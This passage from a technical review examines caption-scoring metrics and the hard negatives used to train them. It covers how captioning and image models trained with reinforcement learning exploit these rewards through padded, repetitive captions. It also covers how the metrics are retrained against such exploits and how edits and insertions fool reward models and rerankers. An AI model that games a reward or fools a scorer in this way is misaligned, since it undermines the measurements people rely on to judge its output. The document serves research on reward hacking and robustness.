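Training has two stages. The first pushes the scores of correct captions towards 1 and wrong ones towards 0. The wrong captions initially contain errors in objects, actions, positions and roles. Errors in numbers are added next, followed by errors about text in the picture. The researchers report that this order worked better than using all the error types at once. The second stage fits the scores to human ratings by minimizing the absolute difference between them.

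They also trained versions of the metric on human ratings alone, to measure what the first stage contributes. In the table, VICR is a benchmark of human ratings. Average precision measures how well the scores separate correct captions from wrong ones when the captions of all pictures are ranked in one list. The other tests are the pair tests described earlier.

| Test | Base, ratings only | Base, both stages | Large, ratings only | Large, both stages |
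|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICR, tau | 77.7 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Flickr8k-Expert, tau | 57.6 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| nocaps-FOIL, average precision | 70.4 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| nocaps-FOIL, pair accuracy | 94.1 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| SugarCrepe, accuracy | 73.6 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Winoground, both matched | 14.3 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 34.5 |
| Long captions, accuracy | 64.6 | 85.5 | 73.7 | 90.7 |

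The paper's text gives the two models' sizes as 222 and 674 billion parameters, but its results table lists them in millions. The table must be right, because the models were trained on a single GPU.

The negatives improve detection of wrong objects much more than they improve agreement with human raters. On nocaps-FOIL, where one object is wrong, they raise average precision by about 15 points. On VICR they raise tau by only half a point, and Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage appears redundant on such benchmarks. A researcher who tested new negatives only by correlation with human ratings could easily discard a useful set.

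Pair accuracy on nocaps-FOIL rises by only four points for the base model, so even without the negatives the metric nearly always preferred the correct caption for a given picture. The metric improves mostly at comparing captions across pictures. The first stage's loss probably explains this, since it gives all correct captions the same target score regardless of the picture, whereas UMIC's loss requires only a gap in score between correct and flawed captions of the same picture.

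The comparison does not isolate the effect of the negatives, because removing the first stage also removes the long descriptions and many of the pictures. Much of the gain on nocaps-FOIL may also come from FOIL-It, which supplies nearly 190,000 pairs with the same kind of error. On SugarCrepe, the larger model gained almost nothing.

### Negatives that are still true

Qwen3 received the caption without the picture, so it could change "feeds" to "strokes" when the girl is doing both, or "coat" to "jacket". Training would then lower the score of a true caption.

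Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, tried to prevent this by starting from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their properties and relations. A program fills a template such as "The (object) is (attribute)" from the graph, then changes one item to make the negative. The program produced about 16 million training captions for some 75,000 pictures.

But scene graphs are incomplete, so a relation missing from the list may still hold in the picture. In one case, the program changed "The towel is on top of the toilet" to "The cat is on top of the toilet", which was also true. In another, it replaced "sleeping cat" with "beautiful cat", which did not contradict the picture.

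To remove the first kind of mistake, the program compares the positions of the two objects in the picture and drops a replacement if the new relation appears to hold. This check does not help with "beautiful". For negatives written by a language model, people or a multimodal judge could do an equivalent check by comparing each negative with the picture.

### Negatives that give themselves away

A negative can also be too easy to recognise without the picture, as SugarCrepe's developers had found with captions made by older rules.

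Dönmez and colleagues measured it by training BERT, a language model, to tell their correct captions from the negatives without seeing any pictures. If the wording gave nothing away, BERT would be right 50% of the time. They revised the program several times and repeated the check:

| How the program chose the replacement | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything else in the same picture | about 70% |
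| Only words that plausibly go together | about 66% |
| The same, matching how often words occur in correct captions | about 58% |
| Only combinations that actually occur in the scene graphs | about 57% |

The first version produced sentences such as "the man is eating a couch". The second avoided most of these but used some relations much more often in negatives than in correct captions, which BERT could exploit. Matching the frequencies brought the largest improvement.

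Captions about counts remained a problem in the final version, where BERT identified 65.5% of them correctly. Most living rooms have one sofa, so even without the picture, a caption that mentions four is probably wrong. On a separate test set written by people, BERT's accuracy was 53.1%.

A dataset can pass the text-only check and still contain many wrong labels, because the check cannot find negatives that are true of the picture. BERT's accuracy was almost the same with the step that removes relations that hold in the picture (57.6%) as without it (57.4%), since "The cat is on top of the toilet" reads the same whether or not the cat is there.

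By this standard, some of BEiTScore's negatives look weak. Gomes and colleagues asked Qwen3 to exchange roles by writing a "wrong and incoherent version" of the caption, and gave "The table sits on the boy" as an example. Such pairs make up about 11% of the fixed training pairs, and a metric could reject many of them without the picture. Negatives with shuffled or repeated words can also be rejected without it, but that is not a defect, because a metric should penalize broken grammar whatever the picture shows.

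Training on the HNC captions raised the accuracy of five older image-text models on the human-written test set from 48–49% to 66–68%. The trained models scored only 50–55% when the pictures were blanked out, so most of the gain came from using the picture. The benefit was much smaller on VALSE, where the same models reached 53–54%. BLIP, a newer model, improved from 53.5% to 69.0% on the HNC test but stayed at about 57% on VALSE. Training on careful negatives can teach a model to use the picture but still help little with differently worded captions.

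### Changing one fact at a time

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used damaged captions to build a general reward model for answers about images. They froze Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, and trained a single layer of weights on its internal states to score a caption above a damaged copy of it. They used no human preference ratings.

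Half of the negatives change a single colour, number, size or position, as in "A girl in a blue coat feeds a white horse". Others change every such word, replace the caption's ending with another's, reorder and drop sentences, or use another picture's caption. Because these are simple text edits, a program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, which tests agreement with human preferences between answers, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

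The researchers also worked out what such training rewards. In an idealised version of their loss, the best possible score for caption y and picture x is

score = (1/β) × log[ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + constant,

where p is the probability of the caption among the positives, q is its probability among the negatives, and β is a fixed setting. The score therefore rises with anything more common in positives than in negatives, including length and writing style.

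Li and colleagues trained one version to prefer human captions over machine captions of the same pictures. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50%. When choosing among machine-written captions, it was worse than random choice at avoiding those that mentioned absent objects. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a machine wrote all the candidates. Cui and colleagues had met a similar problem with rare words.

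The formula also shows why captions of other pictures are poor negatives on their own. Suppose 90% of captions are accurate, whatever the picture. Positives and negatives are then equally likely to be accurate, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio and only the match in topic remains. A model trained only on such negatives told positive from negative in 99% of its own pairs but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. Training on negatives made from the same picture's caption raised the score to 58.2%.

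For edited captions, the researchers consider a simple case in which each edit switches an accurate caption to an inaccurate one or the reverse. If a share η of the originals is accurate, training (with β = 1) separates the two versions by

log[ η / (1 − η) ].

The gap is 2.2 when 90% of the originals are accurate, 0.85 when 70% are, and 0 when 50% are, so occasional wrong labels weaken the training but don't reverse it. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. For example, if a rule kept replacing "sleeping" with "beautiful", the metric could learn to penalize "beautiful".

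Increasing the number of edits per caption from one to about 14 raised the share of held-out pairs the model ranked correctly from 82.0% to 99.6%, but changed accuracy on the two preference benchmarks by less than one percentage point. High accuracy on the kind of negatives used in training may therefore show only that they are easy.

The choice of edits can matter even when a benchmark shows little difference. Li and colleagues trained two versions of their model on different parts of the same data, one with edits that lowered CLIP's similarity score and one with edits that hardly changed it. The two versions scored 59.7% and 60.3%, respectively, on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on a separate test of recognising invented details.

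A useful control is to edit a caption without making it false. A model that has only learned to detect editing would still prefer the original. The smaller of two trained versions preferred the original 51.2% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that it responds to errors rather than to editing. The larger preferred it only 29.1% of the time, so it has some other bias. An untrained baseline that scores captions by their probability under the language model preferred the original 91% of the time.

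Recognising a planted error was much easier than choosing the most accurate caption. Both trained versions ranked a caption above a copy with one error at least 93% of the time. But when the larger one chose among 16 captions of a COCO picture, its choice mentioned an absent object in 37.6% of cases, compared with 34.6% for the captioning model's default caption. A perfect choice would have lowered the rate to 6.6%. A planted error typically changed the score by about as much as scores varied among the 16 captions, or less, so other differences between the captions could easily outweigh an error.

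## Retraining a metric on captions that exploited it

A captioning model trained to raise a metric's score ends up writing captions that the metric overrates. Those captions can then be added to the metric's training data as bad examples, called *self-generated negatives*.

Retraining a metric on captions that exploited it avoids having to guess the errors in advance. UMIC's rules for making flawed captions repeated single words, but the captioning model trained on UMIC repeated whole phrases. Captions from that model would give the metric examples of those repeated phrases. Two papers from 2024 tried this method on metrics built from CLIP. Both report large improvements, but neither asked people to rate the results.

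### Self-Improving: one exploiting caption per image

After testing five metrics as rewards, Ma and colleagues tried to repair one of them, CLIPScore, with a method they call Self-Improving. For each of the 113,287 COCO training images, they used a randomly chosen human caption as the positive example and the caption that the captioning model wrote after reinforcement learning as the negative. This gave 226,574 captions in total.

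They then retrained only CLIP's two projections, the final matrices that map each encoder's output into the shared space. The earlier PAC-S metric also used retrained projections, but its training data included no captions that exploited a metric.

A training batch has N images, N human captions and N exploiting captions. Write s(i, j) for the cosine between image i and text j, and let text i be the human caption of image i. The loss for image i is

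−log [ exp(100·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(100·s(i, j)) ],

where the sum runs over all 2N texts. A second loss runs from texts to images and covers only the N human captions, because no image is the right match for an exploiting caption. Training minimises the average of the two. (The published pseudocode lists 2N correct answers for the N images, which must be a slip.)

The pseudocode doesn't give the factor of 100, but that is the usual value. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every trained CLIP model it covers had a temperature of exactly 0.01, which multiplies cosines by 100, and that most work on fine-tuning CLIP keeps that setting.

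Take the picture of the girl and the horse again, with invented cosines. "A girl in a yellow coat feeds a white horse" has a cosine of 0.30, and the padded caption that ends "in the horse area" has 0.31. Ignoring all other texts, the loss is

log[ 1 + exp(100 × (0.31 − 0.30)) ] = log(1 + e) = 1.31.

If training lowers the padded caption's cosine to 0.25, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−5)), or 0.007. A gap of 0.05 between the cosines, or 0.125 on CLIPScore's scale, is therefore enough to bring the loss close to zero.

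Under the same formula, training lowers each wrong caption's score in proportion to that caption's share of the sum. The padded caption has 73% of the sum when its score is 0.31 and 0.7% when its score is 0.25, so the effect becomes about 100 times weaker. Training therefore concentrates on the captions that the metric currently overrates.

Ordinary fine-tuning provides almost no such push, because a caption about a pair of shoes, with a cosine of 0.10, would add only about two billionths as much to the sum as the true caption does.

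### Flaws Caption

To test the retrained metric, Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called Flaws Caption from 5,000 COCO test images. Each image has ten captions, five written by people and five with the kinds of flaws that training on a metric produces. The test is whether the metric scores a human caption highest among the ten.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned CLIPScore on the same human captions without the exploiting ones. The last column of the table gives Kendall's tau on Flickr8k-Expert, which they report only for the three versions of CLIPScore.

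| Metric | Flaws Caption | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 31.3 | – |
| InfoMetIC | 31.8 | – |
| InfoMetIC plus | 40.8 | – |
| BLIPScore | 58.4 | – |
| CLIPScore | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| CLIPScore, fine-tuned without negatives | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| CLIPScore, retrained with exploiting captions | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The paper doesn't state the chance level, and the figures mean little without it. It describes the task as finding the one sentence most likely to be a human caption. Since five of the ten captions are human and nothing singles out one of them, any of the five presumably counts as right, and a random choice succeeds 50% of the time. (If only one particular caption counted, chance would be 10%, and 55.2 would be a good result rather than the failure that the researchers take it for.)

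CLIPScore does only slightly better than chance, which is 50. UMIC and both versions of InfoMetIC do worse than chance, so they systematically score flawed captions above human ones. UMIC ranked a flawed caption first for more than two thirds of the images. This fits the earlier result that using UMIC as the reward lowered CIDEr scores the most.

The 96.6 is a real change, since the retrained metric ranked a flawed caption first for only about 170 of the 5,000 images. But the measure is lenient, because a metric passes an image if just one human caption ranks first, even if a flawed caption outscores the other four.

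A more serious limit is that the test flaws resemble the training flaws. Both come from captioning models trained to optimize a metric on COCO images, and both sets of good captions are human captions from COCO. Ma and colleagues don't say which models wrote the five flawed captions for each image. If one came from a model trained on each of the five metrics, most of the flawed captions came from models that supplied no training negatives, which would make the result more impressive. If they all came from the CLIPScore-trained model, the benchmark mostly repeats the training task on new images.

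On Flickr8k, retraining with captions that exploited the metric gave a lower tau than fine-tuning without them (56.3 against 57.4), though both were higher than the original metric's 53.5. The researchers point out that Flickr8k doesn't contain the flaws found in those captions, which explains why adding them didn't help, but not why tau was lower. The difference is small and may be due to chance. The original 53.5 is higher than the 51.2 that Hessel and colleagues reported for CLIPScore, so the three numbers are best compared only with one another.

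Changing the two projections was enough to reject most of the flawed captions. A projection is a linear map, so it can only reweight information that the encoder's output already contains. CLIP's text encoder must therefore have represented the flawed captions differently from human ones, and the original projections gave that difference too little weight. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found something similar for swapped colours, which a linear adjustment partly repaired. This kind of repair can't restore a distinction that the encoder has lost, such as an error after the 77th token.

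### Training a captioning model on the repaired score

Ma and colleagues also trained a captioning model with the retrained CLIPScore as its reward, because a benchmark result doesn't show that a metric has become safe to use that way. GPT-4V then scored captions from eight models on 5,000 test images, using a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers report each model's average score and how often its caption scored highest for an image.

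The table gives the lead of the model trained on the repaired metric over each alternative, in points out of 100.

| Compared with | Lead in average score | Lead in share of highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the five original metrics | 19.4 to 28.7 | 18.2 to 27.1 |
| Model trained on CLIPScore fine-tuned without negatives | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Original model, before reinforcement learning | 5.7 | 16.1 |

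Fine-tuning without negatives (the middle row) hardly changed CLIPScore's result on Flaws Caption, which rose from 55.2 to 56.3. Yet a captioning model trained with that version as its reward had an average rating at least 10 points higher than any model trained on an unmodified metric. More than half of the improvement over plain CLIPScore therefore came from fine-tuning on COCO captions, without any exploiting captions. This gain was barely visible in the Flaws Caption results, so the benchmark seems to be a poor guide to how a metric behaves as a reward.

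The two columns also differ on whether the model trained without negatives beats the original model. By subtraction, its average score is about 3 points lower, but its share of highest scores is about 9 points higher. That would happen if it usually wrote better captions and occasionally wrote terrible ones. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. For a picture of a cutting board, the model repeats the word "wooden" over and over, while the model trained with exploiting captions mentions "some wooden utensils".

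Another example suggests that training on the repaired metric improved accuracy as well as grammar. The original model described a pair of scissors "next to a cake". The model trained without negatives corrected the cake to a cloth but ended mid-phrase with "a blue and". The model trained on the repaired metric wrote "a blue pair of scissors next to a blue cloth". The paper has only three such comparisons, and the researchers presumably chose them to show the method working.

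GPT-4V was the only rater. It saw all eight captions at once, in a fixed order, and was asked to consider accuracy, coherence, and verbosity or repetition. Language models used as judges can be sensitive to the order of the options, and mentioning repetition in the prompt will make it affect the ratings. Neither problem is likely to account for a 20-point lead over plainly broken captions. The 5.7-point lead over the original model's normal captions is much less certain, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to use the method. Human raters should have judged at least that comparison.

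### Self-Cap: two exploiting captions per image

*Self-Cap*, the method in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, works on the same principle. For each image, it uses one negative from a captioning model trained on CLIPScore and one from a model trained on PAC-S. Both models were trained on the versions of these metrics that also use reference captions, so the negatives do not result purely from optimizing reference-free scores, although captions from such models are also repetitive.

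Each image is now compared with 3N texts. At the batch size of 256, these are 768 texts: the image's own human caption, 255 human captions of other images, and 512 exploiting captions, two of which belong to the image. As in Self-Improving, the text-to-image loss covers only the human captions.

The training reaches further into CLIP than Self-Improving does. It uses *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

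W′ = W + B·A.

The developers set the rank to 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. A 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 weights, while B and A together have 8,192. This keeps the compute needed for training low and lets the method adjust every layer of both encoders instead of only the last step.

The developers then trained a small captioning model with self-critical training, using the retrained CLIP as the reward. They repeated this with three sets of image features as the captioning model's input. "Repeated words" is the average number per caption. The first row shows the model trained only to imitate human captions.

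| Reward | CIDEr, RN50 | CIDEr, ViT-B/32 | CIDEr, ViT-L/14 | Repeated words, RN50 | Repeated words, ViT-B/32 | Repeated words, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.8 | 112.4 | 126.6 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| CLIPScore | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.76 | 11.17 | 8.79 |
| PAC-S | 32.2 | 40.7 | 51.1 | 5.45 | 5.08 | 4.61 |
| Self-Cap | 72.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.22 |

The improvement is large and appears with all three sets of features. With ViT-B/32, CIDEr rises from 1.1 to 81.4, and the number of repeated words falls from 11.17 to 2.63.

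Self-Cap's captions still repeat words more often than those of the model that only imitates people. Some of this repetition could be harmless, because longer captions contain more words like "a" and "the", which count as repeats. Repeated four-word sequences are a better test, and they appear in about one in 16 of Self-Cap's captions, compared with about one in 200 of the imitating model's. So the retrained metric still lets some real repetition through.

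The remaining gap in CIDEr may partly reflect extra detail in Self-Cap's captions. CLIP retrieved the right image from them 47.1% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the imitating model's captions, though this measure again favours a model trained on a CLIP-based reward.

With RN50 features, the model trained with a separate grammar score in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* reached almost the same CIDEr as Self-Cap, 71.0 against 72.0, and its captions repeated fewer words. On this evidence, negatives from a model that exploited the metric have no clear advantage over a grammar score trained on captions corrupted by rules. Self-Cap is simpler in that it needs only one score.

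The captioning model also did better on pictures from outside COCO. On nocaps, which includes objects that COCO lacks, its CIDEr score was 46.3, compared with 35.7 after training on PAC-S and 9.8 after training on CLIPScore. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by visually impaired people, the corresponding scores were 27.0, 20.1 and 1.3. These gains on new pictures don't show that the metric would catch a new kind of flaw.

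The paper doesn't test the retrained metric directly, either against human ratings or on pairs of captions that differ by one error. It evaluates only the captions produced using that metric, and it does so with automatic scores rather than human preferences.

### Hand-made against self-generated negatives

Self-Cap's developers also compared different sets of negatives. The hand-designed negatives were COCO captions in which a program repeated or removed random words, swapped two words, or replaced a word with another from the vocabulary. The table gives the CIDEr score of a captioning model trained on each resulting metric, with ViT-B/32 features.

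| Negatives used to retrain the metric | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Hand-made | 41.2 |
| From the CLIPScore-trained model | 57.3 |
| From the PAC-S-trained model | 78.9 |
| From both models | 81.4 |
| Hand-made and from the PAC-S-trained model | 70.0 |
| Hand-made and from both models | 60.4 |

Self-generated negatives worked much better than hand-made ones, and adding hand-made negatives to them made the result worse. The second finding is surprising because more variety should make a metric harder to exploit, and the developers don't explain it. The loss may be the reason. A caption with one word changed has nearly the same cosine as the original, and the loss pushes the two apart strongly for as long as they stay close. Much of the limited training capacity may then go into separating near-identical sentences, leaving less for the padded captions.

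The difference between the two captioning models is easier to explain. Captions from the CLIPScore-trained model are so broken that a metric can soon learn to give them low scores, after which they add almost nothing to the loss. Captions from the PAC-S-trained model have fewer than half as many repeated words and look more like normal captions, so they probably stay hard negatives for longer.

I would not conclude from this table that hand-made negatives are useless, though.

 

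The rules behind them were weak. The developers list three typical failures of captioning models trained on CLIP-based scores, including duplicated phrases such as "a cat in the garden and a cat in the garden", but none of their rules clearly produces that failure. The grammar score in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* did use copied phrases, and it removed the most obvious padding.

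The comparison also lacks a version fine-tuned on human captions with no negatives. That version made a large difference in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, so the hand-made negatives may have contributed little or nothing to the 41.2.

CIDEr is the only measure in the comparison that changes much. METEOR stays between 27.1 and 27.5 for all six sets of negatives, which suggests the captions name much the same things and differ mainly in length and wording. The developers don't report repetition for these runs, so it is unclear how many of the captions with lower CIDEr were broken.

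### Labels that nobody checked

Both methods label a caption as bad because of the model that wrote it, without anyone reading the caption first. Most of the labels are probably right, since Ma and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the captions they examined. But a flawed caption can still be mostly true. Their CLIPScore-trained model described a green bus at the side of a road "next to a green tree with", and the only obvious fault is the unfinished ending.

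Captions like this can contain more true information than clean ones. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* measured what percentage of the words in people's notes on the background, objects and relations appeared in each model's captions.

| Reward | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human captions) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CLIPScore | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
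| CLIPScore and grammar | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The difference comes partly from length, since a longer caption has more chances to match a word, and partly from real detail. For a street scene, the CLIPScore-trained model's caption included "a blue advertisement outside a red brick building" before ending in "motion stance p". The picture does have a blue sign, but none of the five COCO references mentions it.

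Suppose that this caption serves as a negative and "people on bicycles ride down a busy street" is the positive. The bicycles appear in both, so they make little difference to the loss. The blue sign and the garbage at the end appear only in the negative, so training can lower the loss by penalising either one. The same follows from Li and colleagues' formula for rewards trained on edited captions. COCO captions are short and plain, so the metric would probably become biased against true details that annotators left out.

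The bias can't have been overwhelming, because Self-Cap's captions became easier to match to their images. But people do value background detail. They preferred the grammar-score model's descriptions of the background to those of the model trained on CIDEr by 53.9% to 25.4%. A repair that discourages such detail would lose some of what made CLIP attractive as a reward.

A metric should not give a caption a low score just because a machine wrote it, or it will underrate good captioning models. When Sarto and colleagues trained PAC-S, they treated captions from BLIP as correct, with a tenth of the weight of human captions. This is compatible with using captions that exploited a metric as negatives, since BLIP had not learned to exploit one.

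### A detector of style or of truth

*LCEval* (2020) trained a caption metric to distinguish human captions from machine captions, as Cui and colleagues had, which avoids the cost of collecting quality ratings. Cui and colleagues' classifier did best at this task when trained without added negatives, but that version also gave high scores to human captions paired with the wrong images. It had learned to recognise human writing and largely ignored the image.

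Self-Improving and Self-Cap have some protection against this, because every batch includes human captions of other images as negatives, and a metric that ignored the image would fail on those. But the protection is weak in the most important case, a false caption that reads like a human one. A metric could reject the captions of other images by broad topic and the exploiting captions by style, and still give a high score to "A girl in a white coat feeds a yellow horse", which resembles neither kind of negative.

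The 96.6 on Flaws Caption doesn't show whether the metric detects flaws or only recognises style, because recognising style would be enough to score well. A text-only model might also do very well on it, as Hsieh and colleagues found for older benchmarks with carelessly made negatives. Ma and colleagues don't report testing one, although the test would take little compute.

### Better labels and what they bought

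Research on image generation gives some idea of what checking the labels would achieve. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs, while their rewards rose. The researchers collected about 200 generated images and sorted them by whether they had such defects. Models made all the images, so an image's origin did not indicate whether it was defective.

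The researchers used these examples to refine the question they put to a multimodal judge, and they used the judge's probability of answering "no defects" as an extra reward. On 202 pairs with one clean and one defective image, the judge had an accuracy of 0.80, while eight existing reward models scored between 0.39 and 0.68. Adding the judge's reward to one based on human preferences raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Inspecting a couple of hundred examples takes little work compared with inspecting the 113,287 that were left unchecked.

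Labeling all of a generator's outputs as negatives can also work. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for an image generator, used high-quality reference images as positives, and updated the reward during training. Human raters preferred the results to those of training on a fixed reward in about 70% of comparisons. The references came from a stronger image generator, so they were better on average, even if some individual labels were wrong. COCO captions are not so clearly better than the output of a good modern captioning model.

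Careful labels don't guarantee a lasting repair either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model for counselling conversations on some 30,000 original examples plus about 15,000 new pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair came from the same model and answered the same prompt. A judge had found at least one known exploit in the rejected reply and none in the preferred one, which also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model.

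This avoids most of the problems with Self-Improving's labels, since neither the source nor the prompt distinguishes good examples from bad ones. The reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. But when Baldo and colleagues trained a language model on the new reward, the model's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The exploits they found this time were mostly different from the ones they had trained against.

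## Testing a retrained metric on errors it has not seen

UMIC was trained on captions with shuffled and repeated words, and it detected shuffling better than the other two metrics that Ahmadi and Agrawal tested. But on Flaws Caption, the benchmark of optimized captions from Ma and colleagues, it scored 31.3%, the lowest of any metric and below the roughly 50% that guessing would give.

### Why UMIC missed the optimized captions

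Noisy scores, unfamiliar text and a simple preference for captions that name more things don't explain the result. Flaws Caption requires picking the best of ten captions instead of the better of two, which is harder for a metric with noisy scores, but noise would pull the result toward 50%, not below it. UMIC was trained on COCO captions, and half the captions in Flaws Caption are human captions from COCO. It did well on the shuffled sentences even though they came from a language model that had rewritten questions and answers. Its score also hardly changed when a sentence named three objects instead of one.

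The most likely explanation is that UMIC's training captions repeated single words, whereas captioning models repeat whole phrases. Deletions in these training captions may have made the problem worse. Lee and colleagues deleted words as often as they repeated them, so a typical ten-word caption also lost one or two words. If the rule treats each word independently, about 80% of ten-word captions have at least one word missing, so UMIC could often reject them without detecting any repetition. Their example, which ends "suitcase suitcase", has also lost the word "who". One of the optimized captions, which describes a dog "on a blanket with a white ball on a rug with a white ball", has no missing or doubled words.

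The training may also have made UMIC easier to exploit. UMIC and both versions of InfoMetIC learned from hand-made wrong captions, and all three scored below 50 on Flaws Caption. CLIPScore and BLIPScore had no such training and scored slightly above 50. But UMIC and InfoMetIC also combine image and text inside the network, so their design could be the cause instead. Another hint is that, in Ma and colleagues' results, the more a metric's score had risen during reinforcement learning, the worse it did on Flaws Caption. This order holds exactly for all five metrics, from UMIC, which rose by 7.5 points, to BLIPScore, which rose by 1.9, although the metrics use different scales.

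Lee and colleagues have a version of UMIC that uses UNITER's original weights, without the hand-made negatives. Testing it on Flaws Caption would show whether the negatives helped or hurt. A score well above 31.3 would mean they did harm.

### Four checks for a retrained metric

UMIC's results suggest testing a retrained metric on more than new examples of the errors in its training data. Four checks cover the main ways it can go wrong:

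1. **Flaws from a different generator.** Test the metric on flawed captions from a captioning model that supplied none of its negatives. For example, a developer could retrain CLIPScore on captions from the CLIPScore-trained model and report separate results for captions from the UMIC-trained one. A metric that fails has learned to recognize one model's habits, such as favorite phrases or a cut-off at 20 words. Another captioning model could probably still exploit it.
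2. **Kinds of flaw absent from training.** Leave out some errors, such as wrong counts or negation, and test on those. A metric that fails may still catch known errors, but a captioning model trained on its score is likely to drift toward the errors it misses.
3. **Correct paraphrases.** Reword correct captions without changing their meaning and see whether they keep their scores. If they don't, the metric has learned to detect edits or unusual wording instead of mistakes, and it will underrate good captions. Agarwal and colleagues recommend controls of matched length for tests of wording. Those matter here because optimized captions are often long, and a metric can learn to penalize length.
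4. **Agreement with raters.** Compare the metric with human ratings of ordinary captions, before and after retraining. A large fall means that the repair has damaged the metric's normal use.

### Which protection carries over to other errors

The evidence on new kinds of error is better for text-scoring models than for caption metrics. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) retrained three types of model against several families of edits and tested each retrained model on every family. Retrievers embed a search query and a passage separately and compare the embeddings, much as CLIPScore does with an image and a caption. Rerankers process the query and the passage together, as UMIC does with the image and caption. Reward models score a chatbot's answer to a prompt.

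The edits fall into four families:

- simple edits to letters and words
- gradient-guided swaps, which use the scoring model's own weights to choose replacement words
- fluent swaps, for which a language model proposes replacements that fit the context
- insertions, which add unrelated text and leave the rest alone.

For edits and swaps, a program changed an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer step by step, keeping the highest-scoring versions. The model failed if the result outranked the good passages or the preferred answer. For insertions, the researchers added an unrelated sentence to a good text and counted any rise in its score as a failure.

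They retrained the models on simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and insertions by making an edited copy of each text and adding a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = max(0, S(edited) − S(original))².

This penalty only discourages the edited copy from scoring higher, whereas UMIC's loss requires a minimum gap between the two scores. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps the words the same but slightly shifts the numbers that represent them inside the model, in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result. Paraphrase training penalizes the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. The combined method uses everything except paraphrases.

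The table shows the results at medium training strength. For edits and swaps, it gives the average number of steps needed to fool the model, counting a failed search as 512, so higher is better. For insertions, it gives the percentage of failures, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Rerankers: simple edits | Rerankers: guided swaps | Rerankers: insertions | Reward models: simple edits | Reward models: guided swaps | Reward models: insertions |
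|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 122 | 61.8 | 21.1% | 97.9 | 93.8 | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% | 256 | 176 | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% | 226 | 258 | 2.04% |
| PGD | 168 | 76.2 | 20.1% | 148 | 123 | 1.99% |
| Insertions | 112 | 52.4 | 0.20% | 163 | 142 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55.4 | 21.1% | 128 | 118 | 2.23% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 0.32% | 276 | 272 | 0.03% |

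Training on one kind of word-by-word edit protected fairly well against other kinds. Rerankers trained on simple edits also became harder to fool with guided swaps, with the average number of steps needed rising from 61.8 to 106. But this training did not protect them against inserted sentences. Training on insertions nearly eliminated that failure in rerankers but made them slightly easier to fool with edits. It gave retrievers little extra protection against edits, but it raised the number of simple edits needed to fool reward models from 97.9 to 163.

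One possible reason is that word-by-word edits usually leave broken text, which a model can learn to recognize, while an inserted sentence is fluent. The padding in optimized captions is more like an insertion, because it adds ordinary phrases and leaves the rest intact. If caption metrics behave like rerankers, training on shuffled words would do little to help them detect padding. UMIC's results fit this explanation.

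The combined method gave the best or nearly the best protection against most kinds of edit. Training on a single kind sometimes worked better against that kind, as it did for rerankers trained on guided swaps (178 steps, against 151 with the combined method). The combined method had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The rerankers' average score on search benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward models' average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

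No method came close to full protection. Fluent swaps still fooled the combined reward model in 97% of cases, though they took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models from one series, and fooling them with simple edits took 198 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters, 347 for the one with 3 billion and 215 for the one with 8 billion. The largest model also failed most often on inserted sentences.

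### Short searches make a model look safe

These failure rates are high partly because the search was thorough, scoring 256 edited versions at each step for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues repeated one test with a smaller search, in which they tested simple edits against the original retriever and against one strongly trained on such edits.

| Search | Original retriever fooled | Retrained retriever fooled |
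|---|---|---|
| 64 versions per step, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 versions per step, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

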